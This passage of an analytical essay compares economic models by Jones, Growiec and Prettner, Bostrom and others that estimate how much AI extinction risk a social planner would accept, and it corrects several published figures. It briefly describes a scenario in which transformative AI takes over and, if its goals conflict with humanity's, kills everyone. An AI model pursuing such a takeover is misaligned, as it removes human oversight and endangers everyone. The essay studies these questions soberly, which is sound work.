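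The table gives the risk cutoff for each combination. The results are Jones's, except for the column for longer lives with ordinary 2% growth, which was added using the same formula.

| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Longer lives, ordinary growth | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Longer lives and 10% growth | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
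| Longer lives and infinite consumption | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For a planner with γ of 2 or 3, longer lives are worth far more than infinite wealth, and their value barely depends on γ. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate r from 2% to 1.5%. If well-being stays constant, the future is then worth 66.7 undiscounted years instead of 50. A 75% chance of 66.7 years is worth 50, so the planner would accept a 25% risk even if consumption never rose again. Jones describes the benefit as "in the same units" as extinction. Both change how much life there is, and extra life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does.

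In the Stanford business school article, Jones said that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or even more. To interpret that figure, readers also need to know how much longer people are assumed to live, because halving real death rates would not double lifespans. Among adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving it at every age would postpone death by only about eight years. Doubling life expectancy would require nearly ending ageing.

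Jones gives a simpler example of a world with the same number of births each year, a fixed lifespan and no discounting. Total welfare is then proportional to the length of life, so doubling the lifespan doubles welfare, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. By the same rule, extending an 80-year life to 88 years would justify a risk of 9%.

The result also depends on births. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when people start living longer, so the population grows faster forever. If the birth rate instead fell by the same half a percentage point as the death rate, r would stay at 2%, and at γ = 2 the cutoff for 10% growth would return to 4.9%, even though survivors would live twice as long. This is because the planner counts the total number of years people live, regardless of how those years are divided among them.

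The same formula also describes a person who discounts their own future at 1% a year, faces a 1% yearly chance of death and gives no weight to future births. At γ = 2, this person would accept a 29% extinction risk in exchange for 10% growth and a halved death rate, whatever happened to the birth rate. So a self-interested person and a planner who also counts future generations can accept the same risk in Jones's main case, but they disagree when longer lives mean fewer births.

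The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* examines the population effect, starting from Jones's cutoff of 30% for infinite consumption and halved mortality. It then assumes that AI also doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, arguing that a technology able to double lifespans could surely affect births too. This raises the cutoff to 52%. If each doubling of the population adds only a fixed amount to welfare, as log utility assumes for consumption, the cutoff is 36%. With even more caution about gambles on population size, it falls to 8%. Jones's planner has bounded utility for consumption but is not cautious in this way about population size.

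Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the cutoffs for wealth alone and for longer lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces Jones's cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as r does, because ordinary growth would bring people close to the utility ceiling anyway. A singularity only gets them there sooner, which has a limited benefit, while extinction would destroy a future of almost unlimited value.

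If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff to 91% at both values of γ. The combined rate r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts for 11 times as much, and the planner would accept a chance of survival as low as one in eleven. Lowering the discount rate minus the birth rate from −0.45% to −0.49% raises the cutoff to about 98%, because the total welfare of the growing population then approaches infinity. The effect is smaller with heavier discounting. If the same difference is 4%, longer lives alone justify a risk of only about 10%.

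Someone who cares a lot about the distant future could use this model to defend accepting either almost no extinction risk or a very high one, depending on whether AI permanently lowers the death rate. The 91% figure assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve it anyway, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and a planner who barely discounts the future would again accept very little risk.

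Log utility therefore gives high tolerable-risk figures, and greater risk aversion gives low ones, only under some assumptions. In Jones's first model, a planner with log utility who faces a 2% yearly hazard accepts no risk. In his second, a planner with γ = 3 accepts a 26.5% chance of extinction if survivors can expect to live 200 years.

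## Comparing figures from different models

At γ = 2, Jones's second model gives a tolerable risk of 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner's model gives about 0.001%. Both figures are estimates of the one-time risk of extinction worth taking for faster growth. They differ more than 4,000-fold mainly because the models assign different values to a year of life.

Similar figures can also come from very different models. Bostrom's figure of 33.3% matches Jones's one in three, but Bostrom's calculation does not include economic growth.

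### Two futures

Growiec and Prettner compare a world in which people keep making the decisions with one in which transformative AI takes over. They define transformative AI as systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that the fastest growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With one, there are two possible outcomes. If the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately and welfare is zero. If its goals match ours, consumption grows much faster forever. The authors try rates from 5% to 40% and use 30% in their main example, based on the historical growth of computing power. The tolerable risk is then

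1 − (welfare without the takeover)/(welfare with a safe takeover)

which is the formula Jones uses for his risk cutoff. These are their results at a discount rate of 3%:

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

They also try γ = 0.7. At that value, with growth of 10% or more, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

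The April 2026 version misstates one of these results. Its section on misaligned AI gives the risk that the planner would accept at γ = 1.5 and 30% growth as "about 0.0028%". The table lists 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%, and the later discussion gives the figure correctly. The error understates the risk as 1 in 36,000 instead of 1 in 360. Growiec lists the article as published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, and 0.28% is the correct figure to quote from either version.

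The table also has a smaller error. At γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 1%, it lists 0.17% for both 5% and 10% growth, but the formula gives 0.11% for 5% growth.

### The value of life inside the formula

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

which becomes log C at γ = 1. Utility is zero when C is 1, and the authors interpret that level as the minimum a person needs to survive. Everything therefore depends on how many of these minimum units people consume today. The paper says only that it starts from today's consumption level, but the table of results is enough to recover the number.

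Under log utility, total welfare is log C/0.03 + g/0.03², where C is present consumption and g is the growth rate. The growth term is 19.4 without AI and 333.3 with it. A tolerable risk of 45.36% requires log C to be 10.76, so C is about 47,000. This value also reproduces other results in the table. C appears to be in dollars per year, which would put the survival minimum at one dollar a year.

At γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, and the calculation for 30% growth goes as follows:

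1. Total welfare is 1/0.03 − (1/47,000)/(0.03 + g).
2. Without AI, g is 0.0175 and welfare is 33.33333 − 0.00045 = 33.33288.
3. With AI, g is 0.30 and welfare is 33.33333 − 0.00006 = 33.33327.
4. The gain is about 0.00038. Dividing it by 33.33327 gives 0.0000115, or about 0.001%.

People today already have 99.998% of the highest possible well-being, so almost nothing is left to gain. In Jones's version, they have about 86% of the maximum.

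The formula also sets the value of a year of life, which is u(C) divided by C × u′(C). Jones adds a constant to his utility function so that this value is always 6. Growiec and Prettner don't, so the value rises steeply with γ. The last column below shows their tolerable risk recalculated with Jones's constant and their own growth and discount rates.

| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | In dollars, at $40,000 a year | Published tolerable risk | Tolerable risk with the value set at 6 |
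|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | $430,000 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | $17 million | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | $1.9 billion | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The two models give similar figures when they use the same value of life. With Jones's value, Growiec and Prettner's figure at γ = 2 is 7.8%, somewhat above Jones's 4.9%, mostly because they assume AI brings 30% growth instead of 10%. Putting Growiec and Prettner's value of 47,000 into Jones's second model lowers his figure from 4.9% to 0.0007%.

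Under log utility (γ = 1), the choice of minimum hardly matters, because multiplying C by 1,000 adds only about 7 to its logarithm. The models therefore roughly agree at γ = 1 but differ enormously at γ = 2, and someone who compared only their log results could easily miss the difference.

Jones's approach has better support here. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million or somewhat more. For a person with 40 years left to live, Growiec and Prettner's formula implies a value of about $690 million at γ = 1.5 and $75 billion at γ = 2. They describe γ = 1.5 as realistic, and it may be a realistic estimate of risk aversion, but the value of life it implies in their formula is far too high.

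Raising the survival minimum would lower the value of life. With a minimum of $400 a year, a year of life at γ = 2 is worth 99 years of consumption and the tolerable risk is 0.5%. Reducing that value to 6 years of consumption requires a minimum of about $5,700, and Jones's formula treats life on less than the minimum as worse than death. With a constant γ of 2, no minimum gives plausible values for both a year of American life and the lives of the very poor.

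### What the comparison leaves out

The two papers also treat medical progress differently. Growiec and Prettner discuss longer lives only as a possible extension and compare them to a fall in the background risk of extinction from asteroids, pandemics or war. They argue that the background risk is tiny next to the danger from AI, since humanity would last hundreds of thousands of years if it faced only natural hazards.

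Growiec and Prettner's published figures are for growth alone, so they are comparable with Jones's growth-only results of 4.9% and 1.9%, rather than his 29% or 26.5%, which include longer lives. In Jones's model, the benefit of longer lives comes from fewer ordinary deaths. If AI halved the death rate he assumes and so took half a percentage point off the 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk would rise to about 17% at both γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

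Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table supports this at γ = 1, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But at γ = 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, as in Jones's second model when AI brings only wealth.

Other figures in the paper answer different questions and shouldn't be compared with these percentages:

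- **Certain extinction at a later date.** With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner chooses AI if extinction is at least 42 years away at γ = 1, or 196 years away at γ = 1.5.
- **Goals that nobody can correct.** The AI starts out safe, but if its goals can't be corrected later, everyone dies after 50 years. At γ = 1.5, the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this, alongside a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction.
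- **A danger that grows with consumption.** If the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner at γ = 1.5 never chooses AI.

The 42-year figure may be the most surprising of these. Under log utility, the planner would accept the certain end of humanity in 2068 in exchange for four decades of 30% growth starting now. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date has 28% of the weight it would have today.

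The paper calls this "uncharted territory" and asks readers to treat its results with caution. It notes that nobody knows whether people's willingness to spread spending over time, which γ also measures, is related to how much extinction risk humanity would accept. It also keeps growth and discount rates constant, and describes its results as extremely sensitive to risk aversion. All of this also applies to Jones's models. The cautions don't mention the value of life, although it accounts for most of the difference between the two papers' results at γ = 2.

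### Paying to remove the danger

Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest share of consumption that a planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome if AI were coming anyway. They report this share only for log utility, because with a higher γ the planner would give up almost everything.

At 30% growth and 3% discounting, a planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The same planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if the only alternative were to refuse AI.

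Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less extreme than it sounds. It divides consumption by eight, and an economy growing at 30% a year grows eightfold in about seven years, so the payment is equivalent to a seven-year delay. Both the risk the planner accepts and the payment are lower when growth is slower. At 5% growth, the planner accepts a risk of up to 8.7% and would pay 71% of consumption to remove a 10% risk.

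The authors overstate their result when they add that society should pay at least 10% of consumption even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger. They represent his view with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of later extinction, but both apply only after a takeover, which they assume he considers very unlikely. The planner who pays at least 10%, however, faces a total risk of about 2%. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, which is roughly LeCun's estimate, the payment at 30% growth and 3% discounting is about 0.2% of consumption.

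Growiec and Prettner conclude from these payments that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But the payments are for removing the risk completely, and their model doesn't estimate how much a given amount of spending would reduce it.

### Jones's spending paper

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts consider AI at least as dangerous, so he suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce its risk might be worthwhile. He acknowledges limits to the comparison, including that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to lose.

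His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the money could remove the whole risk, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year over two decades.

The model in Jones's March 2025 version allows for less effective spending. A typical person faces a one-time extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The person has a γ of 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

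Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal safety spending of between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. The low figure applies when safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the high one when people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with risks of up to 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but optimal spending was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low or safety work was ineffective.

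These results are inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each person about $88,000, based on the $56,000 a year he uses for consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The problem is in the equation for the best level of spending. It counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the lost consumption of only one. Counting all ten years changes the answer a great deal:

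| Risk without safety spending | Best spending as published | Best spending with all ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0% |
| 1%, with one future generation counted | 29.5% of GDP | about 5% |
| 5% | – | about 8% |
| 10% | – | about 16% |

The last column is a recalculation, not a result Jones published. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high. I roughly estimate that some spending would still be justified in about one in six simulations, rather than two in three.

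Jones's case for heavy spending therefore requires either a risk above 1% or some concern for future generations, and both are plausible. He chose 1% to be conservative, and the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers he cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The value of life is also open to dispute. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calculated that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life.

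Jones became more careful between drafts. In the January 2025 version, he wrote that even a selfish perspective "implies that we should be spending significant amounts". By March, he suggested that we "might" spend them.

### Accepting a third and spending heavily

In slides from November, Jones (2025) gave the 33% result and, on the next slide, asked how much we should spend to reduce the danger. Accepting a risk is compatible with paying to reduce it, just as a patient can accept a dangerous operation and still pay for a better surgeon. The extra fee worth paying depends only on how much safer the better surgeon makes the operation.

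Under a single set of assumptions, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a risk of up to 45% and would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk. Jones's two results rest on different assumptions. His one-in-three figure requires log utility, while his spending paper uses γ = 2, at which the planner in his earlier models would accept a risk of only 4% or 5% for growth alone. The spending paper also assumes that AI will be developed whatever the danger. At γ = 2, a planner facing a 10% risk would refuse AI if it brought only faster growth, but would spend heavily on safety if refusing were impossible.

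Spending on safety can also change whether a planner adopts the AI. Suppose the extinction risk is 6% and safety work could bring it down to 4%. A planner with a cutoff of 4.9% would refuse the AI before the work but might accept it afterward.

The spending paper also uses a newer consumption figure, $56,000 a year instead of $40,000. With that figure, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, and the one-in-three result rises to about 43%.

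### Bostrom's life-years

Bostrom leaves consumption out of his first calculation and counts only the remaining years of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

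so the cutoff is 97.1%. If the technology extended remaining life only to 60 years, Bostrom's cutoff would be 33.3%. That is the figure that happens to match Jones's one in three, and it comes from a 50% gain in remaining life with no discounting and no gain in wealth.

This calculation gives no weight to people who don't yet exist, so it treats extinction as no worse than the early deaths of everyone now alive. Jones's planner normally counts future births too. But if there is no discounting and the number of births stays constant, both approaches allow a risk of up to 50% in exchange for a doubled lifespan.

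Bostrom heads his tables "Acceptable AI-risk", but the calculation establishes only that average life expectancy would rise. He advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers", and he goes on to add discounting, better quality of life and reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years. Discounting alone makes a large difference. At 3% a year, the 97.1% cutoff falls to about 44%, because most of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cutoff would be about 72%. (Both figures are calculated from his assumptions.)

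The 97.1% also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's main question is how long to wait while safety improves. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, he finds that the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. In both cases the risk at launch is about 19%. With 3% discounting, the best delay lasts until the risk falls to about 15%. So the risk at the best launch date can be far below the largest risk worth taking over never launching. Similarly, Jones's 33% is below the 61% his planner would accept if the only alternative were no AI.

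### The figures side by side

Two figures in the table are spending as a share of income, not tolerable risks. Values of life are in years of consumption per year lived.

| Figure | Question | Benefit counted | Utility | Value of a year of life | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: 33% | How long should AI run? | 10% growth while it runs, none without it | γ = 1 | 6 | 1% a year until the planner stops |
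| Jones: 4.9% | Adopt AI or refuse it? | 10% growth instead of 2% | γ = 2 | 6 | One-time |
| Jones: 29% | Adopt AI or refuse it? | 10% growth and half the death rate | γ = 2 | 6 | One-time |
| Growiec and Prettner: 45% | Adopt AI or refuse it? | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | γ = 1 | 11 | One-time |
| Growiec and Prettner: 0.28% | Adopt AI or refuse it? | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | γ = 1.5 | 430 | One-time |
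| Growiec and Prettner: 0.001% | Adopt AI or refuse it? | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | γ = 2 | 47,000 | One-time |
| Bostrom: 97.1% | Launch now or never? | 1,400 remaining years instead of 40, for people alive today | Every year counts equally | Not used | One-time |
| Bostrom: 33.3% | Launch now or never? | 60 remaining years instead of 40, for people alive today | Every year counts equally | Not used | One-time |
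| Growiec and Prettner: 87.5% of consumption a year | What is complete safety worth? | Removing a 10% risk | γ = 1 | 11 | One-time |
| Jones: 15.8% of GDP a year, as published | How much should we spend on safety? | Cutting a 1% risk to 0.67% | γ = 2 | 4.5 | One-time, after ten years |

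## Judging whether a figure can guide a decision

If economists agreed on every input in these models, including risk aversion and the value of life, they would also agree on a tolerable-risk figure. They could still disagree about whether anyone should act on it.

### One shared risk or many separate ones

To Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person's risk of death is 10% either way. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that adopting their view could lower the tolerable risk.

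How far it falls depends on how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. If the planner counted it as twice as bad, the cutoff for 10% growth in Jones's second model would drop from 4.9% to 2.5% at γ = 2, and from 35% to 21% near log utility. (These are calculations from his model, not results he published.)

People's views on this are less settled than Jones's remark suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *the psychology of existential risk* (2019) recounts how the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would not see extinction as much worse than near-extinction. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a later survey largely supported his prediction, with only 23% of respondents judging extinction uniquely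 bad. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's. So when people judge extinction uniquely bad, it is partly because of the future it would prevent.

Evolution may provide another reason to fear shared risks. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys this and other inherited attitudes. For example, individuals in two populations might each have either one or three offspring, with equal probability. In the first population, everybody flips their own coin, so numbers double every generation and grow 1,024-fold in ten. In the second, a single coin decides for everybody, so numbers triple after heads and stay the same after tails. Five heads and five tails then produce only 243-fold growth. Individuals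 who avoid the shared coin will eventually outnumber those who don't.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 97% of the population adds about one percentage point to each person's risk of death, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 points. This gap widens as the share of survivors falls, and if nobody survives, later growth cannot make up the loss.

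The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences* (1997), that this could explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. Robson and Robalino also cite laboratory experiments in which people treated shared and separate risks differently, even when they shared the outcome only with others in the room.

The theory has exceptions. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes model births and deaths as continuous instead of generation by generation. If birth and death rates don't depend on age, ordinary shared variation in those rates is no worse than risk that individuals face separately, though they analyse sudden disasters separately. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) found that shared risk to the fertility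 of the young can even speed up population growth.

The theory is also a poor guide to what a government should do. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, whether or not their lives are good. Taken literally, this standard would forbid any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths needs a moral reason for thinking so. They can then add an extra penalty for extinction to Jones's model and recalculate the figure.

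### Who decides, and for whom

A company that takes a one-in-three chance of ending humanity imposes that risk on everybody, including people who would have refused it, whereas a patient who accepts a 40% risk of dying in surgery has agreed to it.

The people who actually decide are also unlikely to choose as the planner would. Growiec and Prettner argue that even firms that want to keep people in charge may have to hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so can undercut them. Shulman and Thornley point to a *winner's curse*, in which several developers estimate the danger and the one who underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. So calculating the planner's figure carefully may have little effect on what happens.

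The planner's single figure also hides the disagreement between rich and poor, which is sharper at γ = 2 than under log utility. A year of life is then worth v(c) = 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to the American average. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% hazard each year. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the average, values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a total risk of 11% under Jones's stopping rule. Someone who consumes $80,000 values it at 13 years and would accept no risk, because the 1% hazard is equivalent to losing 13% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain from growth.

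The risk a person should accept under this rule depends on their own gain from AI as well as their wealth. Based on wealth alone, the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, but their gains could be much larger than average. Under log utility, someone who already consumes $2.2 million a year would refuse AI that raised their consumption by 10% a year, but would accept a total risk of 55% if it raised their consumption by 50% a year. A poor person whose income AI did not raise would accept no risk for the sake of growth. Jones uses a single growth rate, which leaves out this conflict over who benefits.

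Defenders of the planner can reply that all public safety policy imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, and that a government that needed every driver's consent could never set a speed limit. Shulman and Thornley note that presidents since Ronald Reagan have required American agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and that courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored the comparison. The agencies price risks by what citizens are willing to pay to reduce them, so the resulting policies seldom require much more of people than is in their own interest.

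This is a good reply to the view that imposing a risk without unanimous consent is always wrong, but it gives less support to a company that launches a dangerous system. Regulators answer to courts and elected governments, and they can tighten a rule after people die. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction, and no national government can consent on behalf of the rest of the world. A tolerable-risk figure might help a legitimate authority decide, but it doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision.

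### Waiting, safety work and learning

In Jones's second model, society must adopt AI now or refuse it forever. If society can instead wait while researchers make AI safer, the model's cutoff for tolerable risk is a poor guide to when to adopt AI.

A one-time extinction risk of 4% is below the 4.9% cutoff for the planner with γ = 2. But if the risk falls by about 10% for every year of delay, while the economy keeps growing at 2%, the planner does best to wait about 11 years, until the risk is 1.3%. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting would mean more deaths, and the planner would adopt AI immediately at a 4% risk. The cutoff in this case is 29%, but the planner would still wait if the risk were above about 5%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is about 14 years.

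In these results, which extend Jones's model, waiting is worthwhile because safety work protects everyone's whole future. When the risk is 20%, another year of safety work lowers it by about two percentage points, which is worth more than having AI a year sooner.

Tom Houlden's post *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* added pauses to Jones's first model and found that delay does not always help. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, a six-month pause that lowered the hazard by 5% or 10% was often harmful because it postponed the growth. It helped only when risk aversion was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the hazard by 10%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In August 2025, Houlden acknowledged that his results for longer pauses were too pessimistic because his code had missed some cases in which a long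 pause was best.

Society can also use a delay to find out how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, half of the sectors using it can't switch back, and each suffers damage of one to five times its output. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner starts with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adds others as confidence grows.

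The table shows the best schedule in their two main examples, in which the old technology grows at 2% a year. They report full adoption after about 40 years in one example and almost 60 in the other. The other dates come from their formula.

| Growth with the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
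| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, part of the initial delay occurs because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Surprisingly, faster growth postpones full adoption by 16 years. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The postponement requires large damages; when damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption. In Jones's second model, by contrast, faster growth with AI always raises the risk cutoff.

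Most companies would not wait this long, because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose each company counts only the square root of the damage it might cause. In this example, the least dangerous sector adopts the technology at the best time, but the most dangerous sector adopts it about 13 years too early at 2.6% growth and 19 years too early at 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing the technology's use or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors.

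Their schedule doesn't apply directly to extinction, because they have in mind disasters such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, after which some sectors can return to the old technology. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each period it is used. Without learning, AI is worth adopting when the chance of harm is below 25%. If using it for one period reveals the harm and society can then stop, the limit rises to 40%, ignoring discounting. Here faster adoption is better because it reveals whether AI is harmful.

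That argument fails if the harm is extinction, since nobody would survive to use the information. Growiec and Prettner similarly write that people must align transformative AI on the first critical try. Using weaker systems could still reveal problems that stronger ones are likely to share. The case for delay therefore depends on whether research and experience with weaker systems can reduce the danger before anyone builds a system that could kill everybody.

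### Future generations

Jones's planner gives some weight to people who haven't been born yet, but less the later they live. At the combined rate of 2% a year in his second model, the whole population a century from now counts for 14% as much as today's, and the population five centuries from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth as much.

*Longtermists*, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often reject this kind of discounting. Many argue that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with a constant population, and that AI would make everyone infinitely rich tomorrow without lengthening their lives. If γ = 2 and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2%, the tolerable extinction risk without discounting is only about 1 in 140,000, compared with 7.1% in Jones's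 main case. A permanent gain in lifespan could raise the figure enormously, as it can in Jones's own models.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to prevent extinction also make a long, miserable future more likely. The million-year calculation assumes that well-being stays near its maximum, so anyone who expects much of the future to be bad would count extinction as a smaller loss.

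Shulman and Thornley think longtermism is the wrong basis for government policy. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government would have to demand huge sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not support for long. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

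They propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the programme would lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
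2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

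Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance. At the same prices, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Jones's spending model gives a less favourable result once it counts all ten years of costs, mainly because Jones assumes that a dollar of safety work removes only about a seventh as much risk of death.

A government has to decide how much to value future generations before it uses a tolerable-risk figure to approve AI, because the acceptable risk can be 7.1% or 1 in 140,000 depending on what it decides. It can spend more on safety without settling that question.

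### For and against putting a number on it

Jones built his models to see which assumptions change the answer, so they can help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 15% and agree that γ is 2. One expects AI to bring only faster growth and would refuse it, because the cutoff is 4.9%. The other expects it to halve the death rate as well and would accept it, because the cutoff is 29%. They could argue about how dangerous AI is without noticing that they disagree about how much it will improve medicine.

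Refusing to calculate doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a government that permits a dangerous system still accepts its risk, and one that bans it still gives up its benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman began their work because economists had done little to establish whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense. Their model specified conditions under which it does, so other economists could dispute them, as Gans did.

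The case against relying on these figures is that a precise result can make guesses look like knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to include lesser disasters. Their formula uses that guess to calculate the year in which each sector should adopt the technology. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of our world and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That judgment may be reasonable, but multiplying it by the value of a statistical life doesn't make it more certain.

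Acemoglu and Lensman say readers should interpret their conclusions with caution, and Houlden warns against taking his modelling results too literally. But people can more easily repeat a number than the warning that comes with it, and someone who wants to build or ban AI can choose the model whose figure best supports their position.

A figure can guide a decision if the decision stays the same under every set of assumptions the decision-maker finds plausible. If γ is 2 or 3 and AI brings only wealth, the highest acceptable extinction risk in Jones's second model ranges from 1.9% to 7.1%. Someone who accepts those assumptions, including that the choice is between AI now and never, and believes the risk is 15% should refuse AI, because 15% is above every cutoff in that range. If they also consider log utility plausible, they get cutoffs of 35% or more, under which they should accept AI. They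 can't use the model to decide until they have a reason to prefer one utility function over the other.

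## Tracing the quotations from 2023 to 2025

Readers can compare the assumptions behind a tolerable-risk figure with their own only if the person quoting it states them. For the one-in-three figure, a complete retelling would state the assumptions of log utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, mention the much lower results under other assumptions, and repeat Jones's warning that he was not trying to give an exact answer. Web searches found fourteen texts that retell his results or those of Growiec and Prettner. A few are undated, and the rest are from 2023 to 2025. The sample can show which conditions some writers left out, but it is too small to show how often writers in general leave them out.

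### Jones and his hosts

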